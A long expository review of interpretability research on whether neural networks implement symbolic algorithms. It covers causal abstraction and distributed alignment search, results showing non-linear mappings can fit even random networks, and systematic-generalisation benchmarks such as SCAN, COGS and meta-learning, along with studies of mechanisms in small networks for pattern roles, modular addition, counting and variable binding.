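1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
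3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, provided its arithmetic has unlimited precision. In their small trained network, they checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two that produced the same activations. Some language models may violate the third assumption, but this seems to be rare in practice.

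The proof builds the mapping one layer at a time. Since the activations identify the input, they determine Left, Right and anything else the algorithm computes from that input. The mapping assigns each activation pattern that can occur a code in which every coordinate alone identifies the whole pattern. This is possible because the patterns are countable and the real numbers are not. One coordinate can then represent Left and another Right.

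An interchange intervention copies Left's coordinate from one code into another, which usually creates a combination that no ordinary run produces. The mapping must turn this combination back into activations, but nothing restricts which ones. The proof therefore uses activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, which exist by the third assumption. A tiny change to these activations leaves the answer unchanged, so there are more than enough for each combination to have its own.

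In the example, the mapping sends the code for A, A, B, B with a new value of Left to activations that make the network answer "false", whether or not those activations have anything to do with pairs of objects. The mapping in effect supplies the answer, and the network only has to output it. A rotation is far more constrained because the same rotation has to work for every input and every combination, so the proof doesn't work for linear mappings.

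### Mappings for networks that have learned nothing

A perfect mapping could exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with small reversible neural networks as non-linear mappings, in place of rotations. On the trained equality network, the non-linear mappings reached near-perfect accuracy in all three layers, including the third, where accuracy had previously dropped. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex mapping still reached over 80% accuracy.

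In another experiment, they trained networks on a logic task that two algorithms can solve, one computing "(a and b) or (b and c)" and the other "b and (a or c)". They forced each network to use a particular one, so the correct answer was known. With linear mappings, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly in the layer where they had trained it in, while the other scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear mappings, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the correct one.

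They also tested language models from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear mappings reached near-perfect accuracy on models of every size when the weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task.

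The largest model learned to do the task around training step 3,000. The most complex mapping scored almost perfectly at every step, both before and after that point. Simpler non-linear mappings reached that level only as training went on, and linear ones approached it only in the fully trained model.

The sentences used to test these mappings were new, but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for learning and testing, the result for the random network collapsed:

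| Mapping | Random weights, familiar names | Random weights, new names | Trained, familiar names | Trained, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Well short of perfect | Fails | Close to perfect | Fairly high |
| Non-linear | Near-perfect | Fails | Near-perfect | Perfect |

Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data, or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs. They describe the mapping in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

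A third algorithm for the equality task stores a copy of x1 and does everything else in one step. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect mapping exists for this algorithm, but the learned mappings scored around 50%. A non-linear mapping trained on only 1,000 interventions got over 99% of them right, apparently by memorising them. When trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded about 55% even on the training interventions, apparently because there were too many to memorise.

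The linear results are encouraging, but they don't prove that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view for the Pythia models but admit they can't justify it formally. In some cases the patched network scored higher than the unpatched model does on the task, which suggests that a linear mapping can do some of the task on its own.

### Rocks that run programs

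The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be matched with the program's states, then ordinary objects run every program. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states, which someone can label as the steps of a chess program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

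Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the matching must preserve causal relations. On his account, a program's state has several components, each of which must match a separate part of the physical system. Those parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock fail this test because they match only what happened, not what would have happened if the chess position had been different.

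Interchange interventions test counterfactuals of that kind, so causal abstraction seems to make Chalmers's reply precise. But Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem raises a stronger form of the triviality problem, because a complex enough mapping passes the causal test too.

They illustrate the worry with a circuit for the equality task that computes Left and, separately, the final answer, but never computes Right. Since Right is true exactly when Left agrees with the answer, a mapping can define Right from those two values, and the circuit then counts as implementing the original algorithm. But changing Left while keeping Right fixed in this circuit requires replacing the function that computes the answer, whereas in the original algorithm it requires overwriting only one value.

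*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which changes of description avoid this trouble. Suppose each high-level variable has its own block of numbers in the network. Rearranging the numbers inside a block, or moving them to new positions, preserves every abstraction based on those blocks. Any change that mixes blocks in some other way breaks at least one such abstraction. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger learned how to edit variables in one network and transferred the edits to another, where the edits had approximately the intended effects. This matters to an overseer who has to find the same variable again after retraining.

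Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep the permissive definition of implementation, because even with a contrived mapping we know, in principle, how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. People see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. So the mappings worth accepting as explanations are those that help with such predictions.

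If a child who has learned the equality task with shapes and faces really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should immediately be able to do the task with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, whatever stood for Right never represented sameness in general. On this view, there may be no single correct class of mappings. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear mapping, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly. Researchers who allowed only rotations would miss such variables.

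The experiment with new names supports this answer, since it distinguished the trained network from the random one when ordinary test accuracy had not. The result is less reassuring to overseers than to scientists, because overseers can easily try new names but often can't test the rare situations that worry them most.

### Simple mappings can mislead too

The theorem needs very complicated mappings, but allowing only simple ones doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the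 second is.

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every set of units. They tested two candidate algorithms, and each fitted in several different places with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also started from the network, looking for parts that compute XOR by themselves. They found many, and each allowed several interpretations.

Two-input XOR has only four possible inputs, so few interventions could distinguish one algorithm from another. Larger tasks allow more. How much uniqueness matters is also debatable. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or let people manipulate it. That might be enough for a warning system, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to rewrite a network's goal, because two explanations that agree on every test so far could imply different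 edits.

Linear mappings can also produce spurious variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly makes verbs singular or plural, to which someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing in the model reads this unit. Its value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", while a direction that the model does use has the value −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then represented as (−3, −1) and "the woman" as (3, −1).

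A mapping may pick out the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. Moving "the man" along the diagonal until its value on that variable matches that of "the woman" adds 3 to both numbers and gives (0, 2). Because the second number is then positive, the model outputs "are" instead of "is". The intervention makes it look as if the model's choice between singular and plural depends on gender, although the unit that encodes gender has no effect on anything.

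They call such a variable a *parasite feature*. It links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that drives the output. Real models have no such added unit, but they contain directions that separate inputs without driving the output in question. Distributed alignment search with linear mappings found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be faithful.

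Researchers haven't settled on a stricter standard. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) unifies several definitions of causal abstraction and notes that researchers don't agree on which to use when. It adds a stronger definition, which requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to some part of the network's computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) observes that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. It tries to avoid this problem by testing whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what that interpretation is.

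### What a claim of recovered structure must state

Given these results, a claim to have found a variable with 95% accuracy means little unless the researchers also report which class of mappings they searched and how many dimensions they allowed for each variable. Reaching 95% with a rotation is much stronger evidence than reaching it with an eight-layer network, and allowing more dimensions generally raised the scores of Sutter and Minder's non-linear mappings.

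The claim must also specify the mapping's training inputs, its test inputs, and whether the test inputs contained new names or objects or just new arrangements of old ones. An overseer who wants to use the variable on a different kind of input needs a test on that kind of input.

A claim that a network implements an algorithm also needs controls. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised copy of the network shows how much of the score comes from the mapping. Testing rival algorithms shows whether the result favours the proposed one, and testing a network trained to use a known algorithm shows whether the method can recover it. Searching for a variable that the network has no reason to use, such as one that makes gender decide whether a verb is plural, helps to expose mappings that score well without reflecting what the network computes.

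Distributed alignment search is much easier to apply to equality than to a goal or a belief, because researchers must specify in advance what the network should do once the variable has changed. Anyone can work this out for pairs of shapes. For a system's overall goal, someone would have to supply the correct behaviour under a different goal for enough cases to learn the mapping.

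## Behavioural tests of systematic generalisation

In a behavioural test, researchers train a network on some combinations of familiar parts and check whether it can handle combinations they held back. Unlike interchange interventions, these tests don't require access to the network's activations or a guess at its algorithm. Networks did very poorly on early tests of this kind. They did very well on later ones, but their success turned out to be uneven.

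### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a simple grammar builds from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni used SCAN to test recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

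After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Lake and Baroni then withheld particular kinds of command from training. In one test, the training set included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%. In another test, the networks trained on all commands that need up to 22 actions, and the best score on commands that need more was 20.8%.

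The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" went much better, with a best score of 90.3%, probably because the networks had seen the action in many contexts as part of other commands, such as "walk left". The remaining errors were strange in a way that the average score does not show. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined another command to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice".

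Lake and Baroni also added a few longer "jump" commands to the training data. The network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right when 8 were added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. If it had learned a rule for "twice" and learned that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", its accuracy should have risen all at once. The gradual improvement suggests that the network was extending what it had learned to similar cases.

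Later work made SCAN scores harder to interpret. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to Vegner and colleagues, the paper showed that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without any structured representations. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors were still unsystematic. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, take this as a sign that the networks hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

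### COGS and the notation problem

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The network translates each sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" states that item 1 is a hedgehog, item 4 is the cake, and item 2 is an eating event in which item 1 eats and item 4 gets eaten. The numbers are word positions, counting from zero. "Hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, but the test also uses it as an object, in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test covers 21 kinds of case held out of training, with 1,000 sentences for each.

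Networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds seen in training, but averaged only 16–35% on the held-out cases, depending on the network's design. Networks that differed only in their random seed often got quite different scores. The networks did worst when the sentence structure was new. For example, the training data included phrases like "the cake on the plate" as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but never as subjects. Accuracy was close to zero on sentences like "The cake on the table burned".

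*ReCOGS* (Wu et al., 2023) found that incidental details of the formulas had a large effect on these scores, which had seemed to be strong evidence that the networks couldn't interpret basic English systematically. For instance, phrases like "the cake on the plate" come late in the training sentences, so they tend to go with high numbers in the formulas. When Wu and colleagues removed redundant symbols and changed the numbering without changing the meanings, the same kinds of network did much better on new structures. Some of the original failure was therefore due to the awkward notation in which the networks had to write their answers.

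### Practice on thousands of invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with a new training method, *meta-learning for compositionality*. They trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has, on 100,000 small problems. Each problem gives a few phrases of an invented language with their meanings, followed by a new phrase to interpret. The words change meaning from one problem to the next, so the network has to work out their meanings from the examples in its input instead of memorising them.

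These are some of the examples from one version of the test language, in which phrases stand for rows of coloured circles:

| Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times. "Zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Another example shows that "blicket" means pink. "Gazzer" appears in the examples only by itself, much as "jump" did in SCAN.

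One test phrase is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The words before "kiki" mean green red green, and those after it mean yellow yellow yellow. Swapping them gives yellow yellow yellow green red green.

Lake and Baroni gave ten such phrases to 25 people, who got 80.7% right. The best network got all of them right when it gave its most probable answer, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9% over ten training runs. They had also trained it to reproduce common human mistakes, such as giving exactly one colour for each word. When they sampled its answers instead of taking the most probable one, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. It predicted people's answers better than a rule-following program that made arbitrary slips, and about as well as a program with the human biases built in.

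The method also greatly improved results on the older benchmarks. For these, Lake and Baroni repeatedly reassigned the meanings of words during training, which requires a little prior knowledge of how the language works. The table gives the share of correct answers for the same transformer with ordinary training and with meta-learning.

| Held out of training | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
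|---|---|---|
| SCAN: "jump" in longer commands | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN: "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN: "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS: known words in new roles | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The meta-learned network, however, got nothing right on SCAN's longer commands or COGS's new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni class these as tests of *productivity*, the ability to handle ever longer and more complex expressions, which they consider largely separate from systematicity. They concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

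### The same network on other phrases

Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt that the network even behaves systematically. They took the version trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had found the most systematic, and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new test phrases in the same language. They ran each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the phrases right and always got 25 wrong, and its success on the other 24 depended on the assignment. If ten phrases were drawn at random from the hundred, the chance that all ten would be among the 51 it always got right is less than one in a thousand. The ten in the original test must therefore have been easier than most, and some were very short, such as "gazzer wif".

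One phrase they studied closely has the form "fep zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which means green green green red green red. The network got it right in 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a different grouping of the words also counts as correct. Success varied from 16% when the held-out colour was yellow to 62% when it was green, although the colour should make no difference. The original test included the same phrase with "gazzer" in all three places. The correct answer to that version is six greens, so a network that put the pieces in the wrong order would still get it right.

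The closest Lake and Baroni seem to have come to a reply is Lake's suggestion, in correspondence with Goodale and Mascarenhas, to shuffle the examples in case the network had trouble with one particular order. This raised the score from 46% to 64%. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the improvement as a further failure, since the order of the examples has no bearing on what the words mean.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed what "wif" does. In training, every rule of this kind had produced between two and eight colours. The network couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times or to write it just once. With such a rule among the examples, it even failed to copy an answer given in its input. They then trained a new network without any rules of length four. It couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, though its training included both shorter and longer rules.

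Lake and Baroni acknowledged in 2023 that the method doesn't extend to problems outside the range covered in training. They also reported over 99% accuracy on 26 rules that were new to the network, which seems to conflict with the later results, but all 26 had the maximum length of eight. So the network could learn a complicated new rule if its length was familiar, but not a trivial one of an unfamiliar length. A system with a general notion of repetition would be unlikely to show this pattern.

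Nobody has tested people on the new phrases, and people made many mistakes on the old ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and this seems right for the missing length of four.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) raised a related doubt about how new the test problems were. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages for validation. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of them used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. Even so, the network scored only 41%, 52% and 54% on its three worst languages. In the worst, it kept treating a word that means "twice" as if it meant "thrice", which contradicted the examples it was given. Woydt and colleagues appear to have tested the version that was also trained on human mistakes, so that training may explain some of the errors. It can't explain the results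 of Goodale and Mascarenhas, who used the version without it.

Meta-learning can still be useful. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that another network, after similar practice, did well on pairings of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. But the limits of the network's ability followed the limits of its training data, which is a problem for an overseer because few people know the limits of a large model's training data.

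Woydt and colleagues distinguish errors that follow from a mistaken assumption from errors that have no pattern. The distinction matters because people can find and correct the mistake when a system consistently misreads a word, but they can't do much about a failure that depends on whether the colour yellow is involved.

### Large language models

In 2023, Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on their colour language. It got 58% right when the examples ran from shortest to longest and 14% when they came in random order. These results are out of date. Language models have since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years, and disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, which had been open for around 80. A general inability to work with symbols is no longer a plausible explanation when a current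 model fails on a new combination of familiar parts.

These results don't show that the models have symbols inside. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), an essay in defence of connectionism, argues that mathematicians find proofs mainly by intuition and use written symbols as a tool, and that language models do much the same. On this view, people learn symbol manipulation with effort and never perfect it. According to the essay, adults may agree with the systematic answer only 70–90% of the time when they learn something new, a range that includes Lake and Baroni's 80.7%.

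The essay also compares two systems that attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's 2024 system reasoned in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step, and reached the silver-medal standard. A 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. This comparison is weak evidence about symbols, because the underlying models also had a year to improve. A stronger point is that a model that writes out its working, or runs a program, can get some of its systematicity from the text or the program. A correct proof from such a model shows that the whole process respects the rules of mathematics, but not which part of that process lies in the network's activations.

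Testing large models on new combinations is also difficult because few people know what is in the models' training data. Vegner and colleagues use a standard that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is *strongly systematic* if it can handle a word in a grammatical position that the word never occupied in training. Checking this requires knowing what the training data contains, so Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. Newly invented words avoid part of the problem because they can't be in an existing model's training data, but a rule such as "repeat three times" almost certainly is.

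### Rules, tables and shortcuts

A neural network can give the right answers by applying a rule, by looking them up, or by combining many shortcuts that each work on some of the inputs, so right answers alone don't show which it used. Psychologists had the same difficulty interpreting animals' success on the same–different task. In one version, an animal sees a pair of matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mixed one. Vegner and colleagues recount that later experiments found some animals were responding only to how varied the items were, without comparing them, even though success had seemed to show that they understood sameness as a relation.

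More testing helps to show whether a network uses a rule or shortcuts, but only up to a point. Researchers can test all 20,910 SCAN commands, but a language with 1,000 words has a billion possible three-word strings, and a million tests would cover only one in a thousand of them. Scores on the tested strings can be identical in both cases, but they are a good guide to the other strings if the network uses a rule and may not be if it uses shortcuts.

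How fast a network learns is further evidence of whether it generalises systematically. Vegner and colleagues reason that a systematic learner should need data in proportion to the number of concepts, because it can immediately combine each new concept with all the old ones. An unsystematic learner may need exponentially more. They cite experiments with image generators in which the training needed for a new combination grew exponentially with the number of features that distinguished it from familiar ones. This evidence is still indirect, but it is harder to produce by accident than a high score.

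Vegner and colleagues also describe a transformer that learned to predict the next turn very accurately from records of taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its predictions implied a street map with roads that don't exist. This made little difference on ordinary routes, but when researchers forced the model to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

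## Small networks trained under controlled conditions

Researchers who train a small network from scratch know exactly what is in its training data, which they rarely know for a chatbot. They can also change one feature of the data or the design, train the network again, and check whether its internal mechanism has changed.

### A variable for A or B

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers with the same design as GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, but only on short sequences of arbitrary tokens. With words in place of the tokens, one input might be "cup tree cup lamp door". The first three words follow the pattern ABA, and the network has to complete a second example of it, so the answer is "lamp". In "cup tree tree lamp door", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "door". In the basic version, any word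 can fill either role, so the network can't identify the pattern from a single word.

A network could solve this with one variable that records whether the third word has role A or role B. Li and Webb found three attention heads early in the network that seem to compute this variable. At the third word, these heads draw information from whichever earlier word matches it, and their output depends on the pattern rather than on the words. To test this, they swapped the heads' activity between inputs that end in the same word but follow different patterns, such as "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". The swap pushed the network towards the other pattern's answer.

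Their main test swaps the role itself. For each pattern, ABA and ABB, they averaged the network's activity at the third word over 1,000 inputs. Both sets of inputs used the same words, so the difference between the two averages reflects only what the network stores about the pattern. They then took a new ABA input, subtracted the ABA average at the third word and added the ABB average, at every layer at once. An input flips if the network then outputs "door" instead of "lamp", and the *flip rate* is the share of inputs that flip.

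Because the edit is an average, it can work only if the network stores the role in much the same way whatever the words are. The edit also can't supply the answer directly, because this kind of transformer processes the third word without access to the words after it. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that the network uses a variable for the role. A low flip rate could mean that the network has no such variable, or that it stores the role separately for each word, so that the average doesn't fit any of them.

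The network then has to apply the pattern. At the last position, its early layers held the two candidate answers in separate subspaces, one for each role. The middle layers rotated this activity for one pattern but not the other, which moved the correct candidate to where the output layer reads it. Probes supported this account. Li and Webb trained a probe on one pattern to tell whether the first candidate was correct, then tested it on the other pattern, where the correct role is the opposite one. The probe tracked the role up to layer 4 and the answer from layer 7. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that additional attention heads apply the pattern in the pretrained language models that inspired the study.

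### High accuracy without the variable

Li and Webb then varied how diverse the training data was.

| What they varied | Flip rate, least diverse data | Flip rate, most diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
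| Share of words with a fixed role | Near 0% when all had one | 98% when none had one |

The networks trained on only 200 examples also failed on new inputs, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. In the fixed-role experiment, half the words appeared in training only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could learn each word's role instead of comparing words. This experiment is more troubling because the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing while accuracy on new inputs of the same kind stayed near the maximum.

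Li and Webb measured those flip rates on inputs that reversed the roles, with A words serving as B and B words as A. With 100 words, accuracy on the reversed inputs fell as well, so a behavioural test could have exposed the problem, but only if it reversed the roles. With larger vocabularies, the networks handled reversed inputs even when every word had kept a fixed role throughout training. They apparently didn't rely on those fixed roles, although doing so would have worked for every training input.

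The vocabulary experiment separates accuracy from mechanism more cleanly, because it doesn't involve reversed roles. Fifty words allow about 11 million inputs, and the networks trained on 2 million, so they couldn't have memorised the rest. Their flip rate was still zero when they first reached 95% accuracy. It rose sharply only after about six and a half times as much training, long after accuracy had levelled off.

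Li and Webb think the networks first used simple statistics about words, which become less practical as the vocabulary grows. A much smaller transformer, with half a million parameters instead of 86 million, supports this. It took longer to learn the 50-word task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did, perhaps because it was too small for the statistical solution. The effect of the number of patterns is less clear than the table suggests, because the two original patterns were three words long and the ten patterns were five words long, such as ABCBA. The extra length may explain part of the difference.

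### Attention turns out to be unnecessary

Li and Webb separately changed three features of transformers that look well suited to symbols. They gave each input position its own weights in part of the network, made the attention heads use one set of weights for three separate jobs, or replaced the formula the heads use to compare tokens. The flip rate stayed at 100% after the first two changes and was about 90% after the third. They then removed attention altogether by using a multilayer perceptron, which reached 100% in all five runs but needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

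The result for the perceptron is somewhat weaker evidence than the same number for a transformer. A perceptron receives the whole input at once, so Li and Webb had to add the averaged difference to all of its activity, not just to the activity for the third word. They may have flipped an instruction such as "copy the fourth word" rather than a role attached to the third. Li and Webb say they don't know how the perceptron implements the mechanism.

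A second task gave similar results. The network reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must output "tall", which requires binding each name to its attribute. Swapping the markers that tie names to attributes flipped every answer when any word could be either a name or an attribute, but only 44% of answers when each word had a fixed role. With a vocabulary of five, the rate was 23%. Perceptrons again matched transformers.

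### Adding on a clock

Researchers had trained small networks in order to study how they work before these experiments. In the best-known case, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3. The network was trained on the equivalent of a clock with 113 positions.

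The network represents a number *a* by a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It needs the point for *a* + *b*, and can get it by multiplying coordinates:

- cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
- sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

It then scores each possible answer *c* with a third identity:

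- cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer to 10 + 5 is 3. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1, but the wrong answer 4 scores nearly as high, at 0.87. With *k* = 5, the right answer still scores 1, and 4 scores −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 4. Nanda's network combined five values of *k* in this way: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

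Removing any one of the five waves made the network noticeably worse, while removing everything else from its output scores cut its error measure by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses these waves, but getting it took a great deal of manual work on one tiny network.

Nanda and colleagues also followed the waves as they trained the network on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, a delayed jump known as *grokking*. The wave mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when a mechanism forms, since the mechanism appeared well before good accuracy on new inputs here and long after it in Li and Webb's 50-word experiment.

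### A rival algorithm, or the same one

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can solve the task differently. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of half past seven, and twice 7.5 is 15, or 3 o'clock. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy, three gave 91%, and the complete network gave 100%.

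Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one algorithm to the other by weakening the attention heads or widening the layers. Networks using either algorithm reached perfect accuracy. Many other networks used neither, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in neat circles.

Later work disputes the split between Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied hundreds of new networks and the Clock and Pizza models published by Zhong's team. Just after attention, where the two algorithms should differ, both designs had nearly the same flat disc of midpoints. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues,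 2025) goes further, treating all the earlier accounts as versions of one strategy. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. Similarly, each group of units in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

Whether there are two algorithms or one depends partly on the level of detail used to compare them. Someone who wants to edit an intermediate step of the computation has to know whether it represents an angle or a midpoint. Reaching the new account took more than two years, even though this is one of the most closely studied toy problems in the field, and the account assumes a model of the units that may not apply to the networks without circles. Different algorithms can also behave differently on new inputs. *Transformers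 Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that only one of the two algorithms it studies works on longer lists.

### Counting with and without a stored count

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) studies networks trained on a task with an obvious variable. The network reads up to 20 tokens, then a signal, and must then produce the same number of tokens. One simple program for this task counts up before the signal and down after it. Another keeps two separate counts and stops when they are equal.

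In recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-length list of activations from one token to the next, distributed alignment search found a single count that goes up and then down. The count was not stored in individual units. In one network, two units followed it closely, but swapping their values produced the right behaviour only 40% of the time. The count was also not perfectly discrete, even though the task involves only whole numbers. Swaps worked less well for large numbers and for numbers that were far apart. This may be because the networks were trained more on small numbers.

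When the task was changed slightly so that the tokens to count and the tokens to produce were the same symbol, rotations no longer reliably found either program's variables. Grant and colleagues then allowed linear mappings that can also stretch and skew the space. These scored over 95% for both programs. One count can be computed as the difference between the other two, so a flexible enough linear mapping can build either program's variables from the same activity. The mappings couldn't fit just any program, since a third scored only 72% and 89% on the two versions of the task. But a high score didn't show which of the first two programs the network had learned.

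Two-layer transformers solved the task without keeping a count. When Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's intermediate activity at the current token with activity from a different sequence, its behaviour stayed the same about 96% of the time, because it recomputed the answer from the earlier tokens. Two layers are far too few to keep a running count up to 20, because a transformer needs another attention layer each time it passes the total from one token to the next. Although the network behaves as if it were counting, an overseer looking for a stored count to edit would find none. A transformer that writes out its working can keep the total in the text.

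### Following chains of assignments

Deeper transformers can follow short chains of steps internally. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", mixed with irrelevant ones, and the model had to give the value of w. Reaching the answer, 2, takes three steps, and the longest chains took four.

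The network first learned only that the answer is a digit, which gave it 12% accuracy. It then jumped to 56% by favouring numbers on the first two lines, where long chains often start. Much later it learned to trace the chains and passed 99.9%. By then, attention heads were carrying the number from line to line along the chain, and one head handled both the second and third steps. Wu and colleagues located one subspace for numbers and another for variable names. Swapping the contents of the number subspace had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping those of the variable-name subspace did so 87% of the time.

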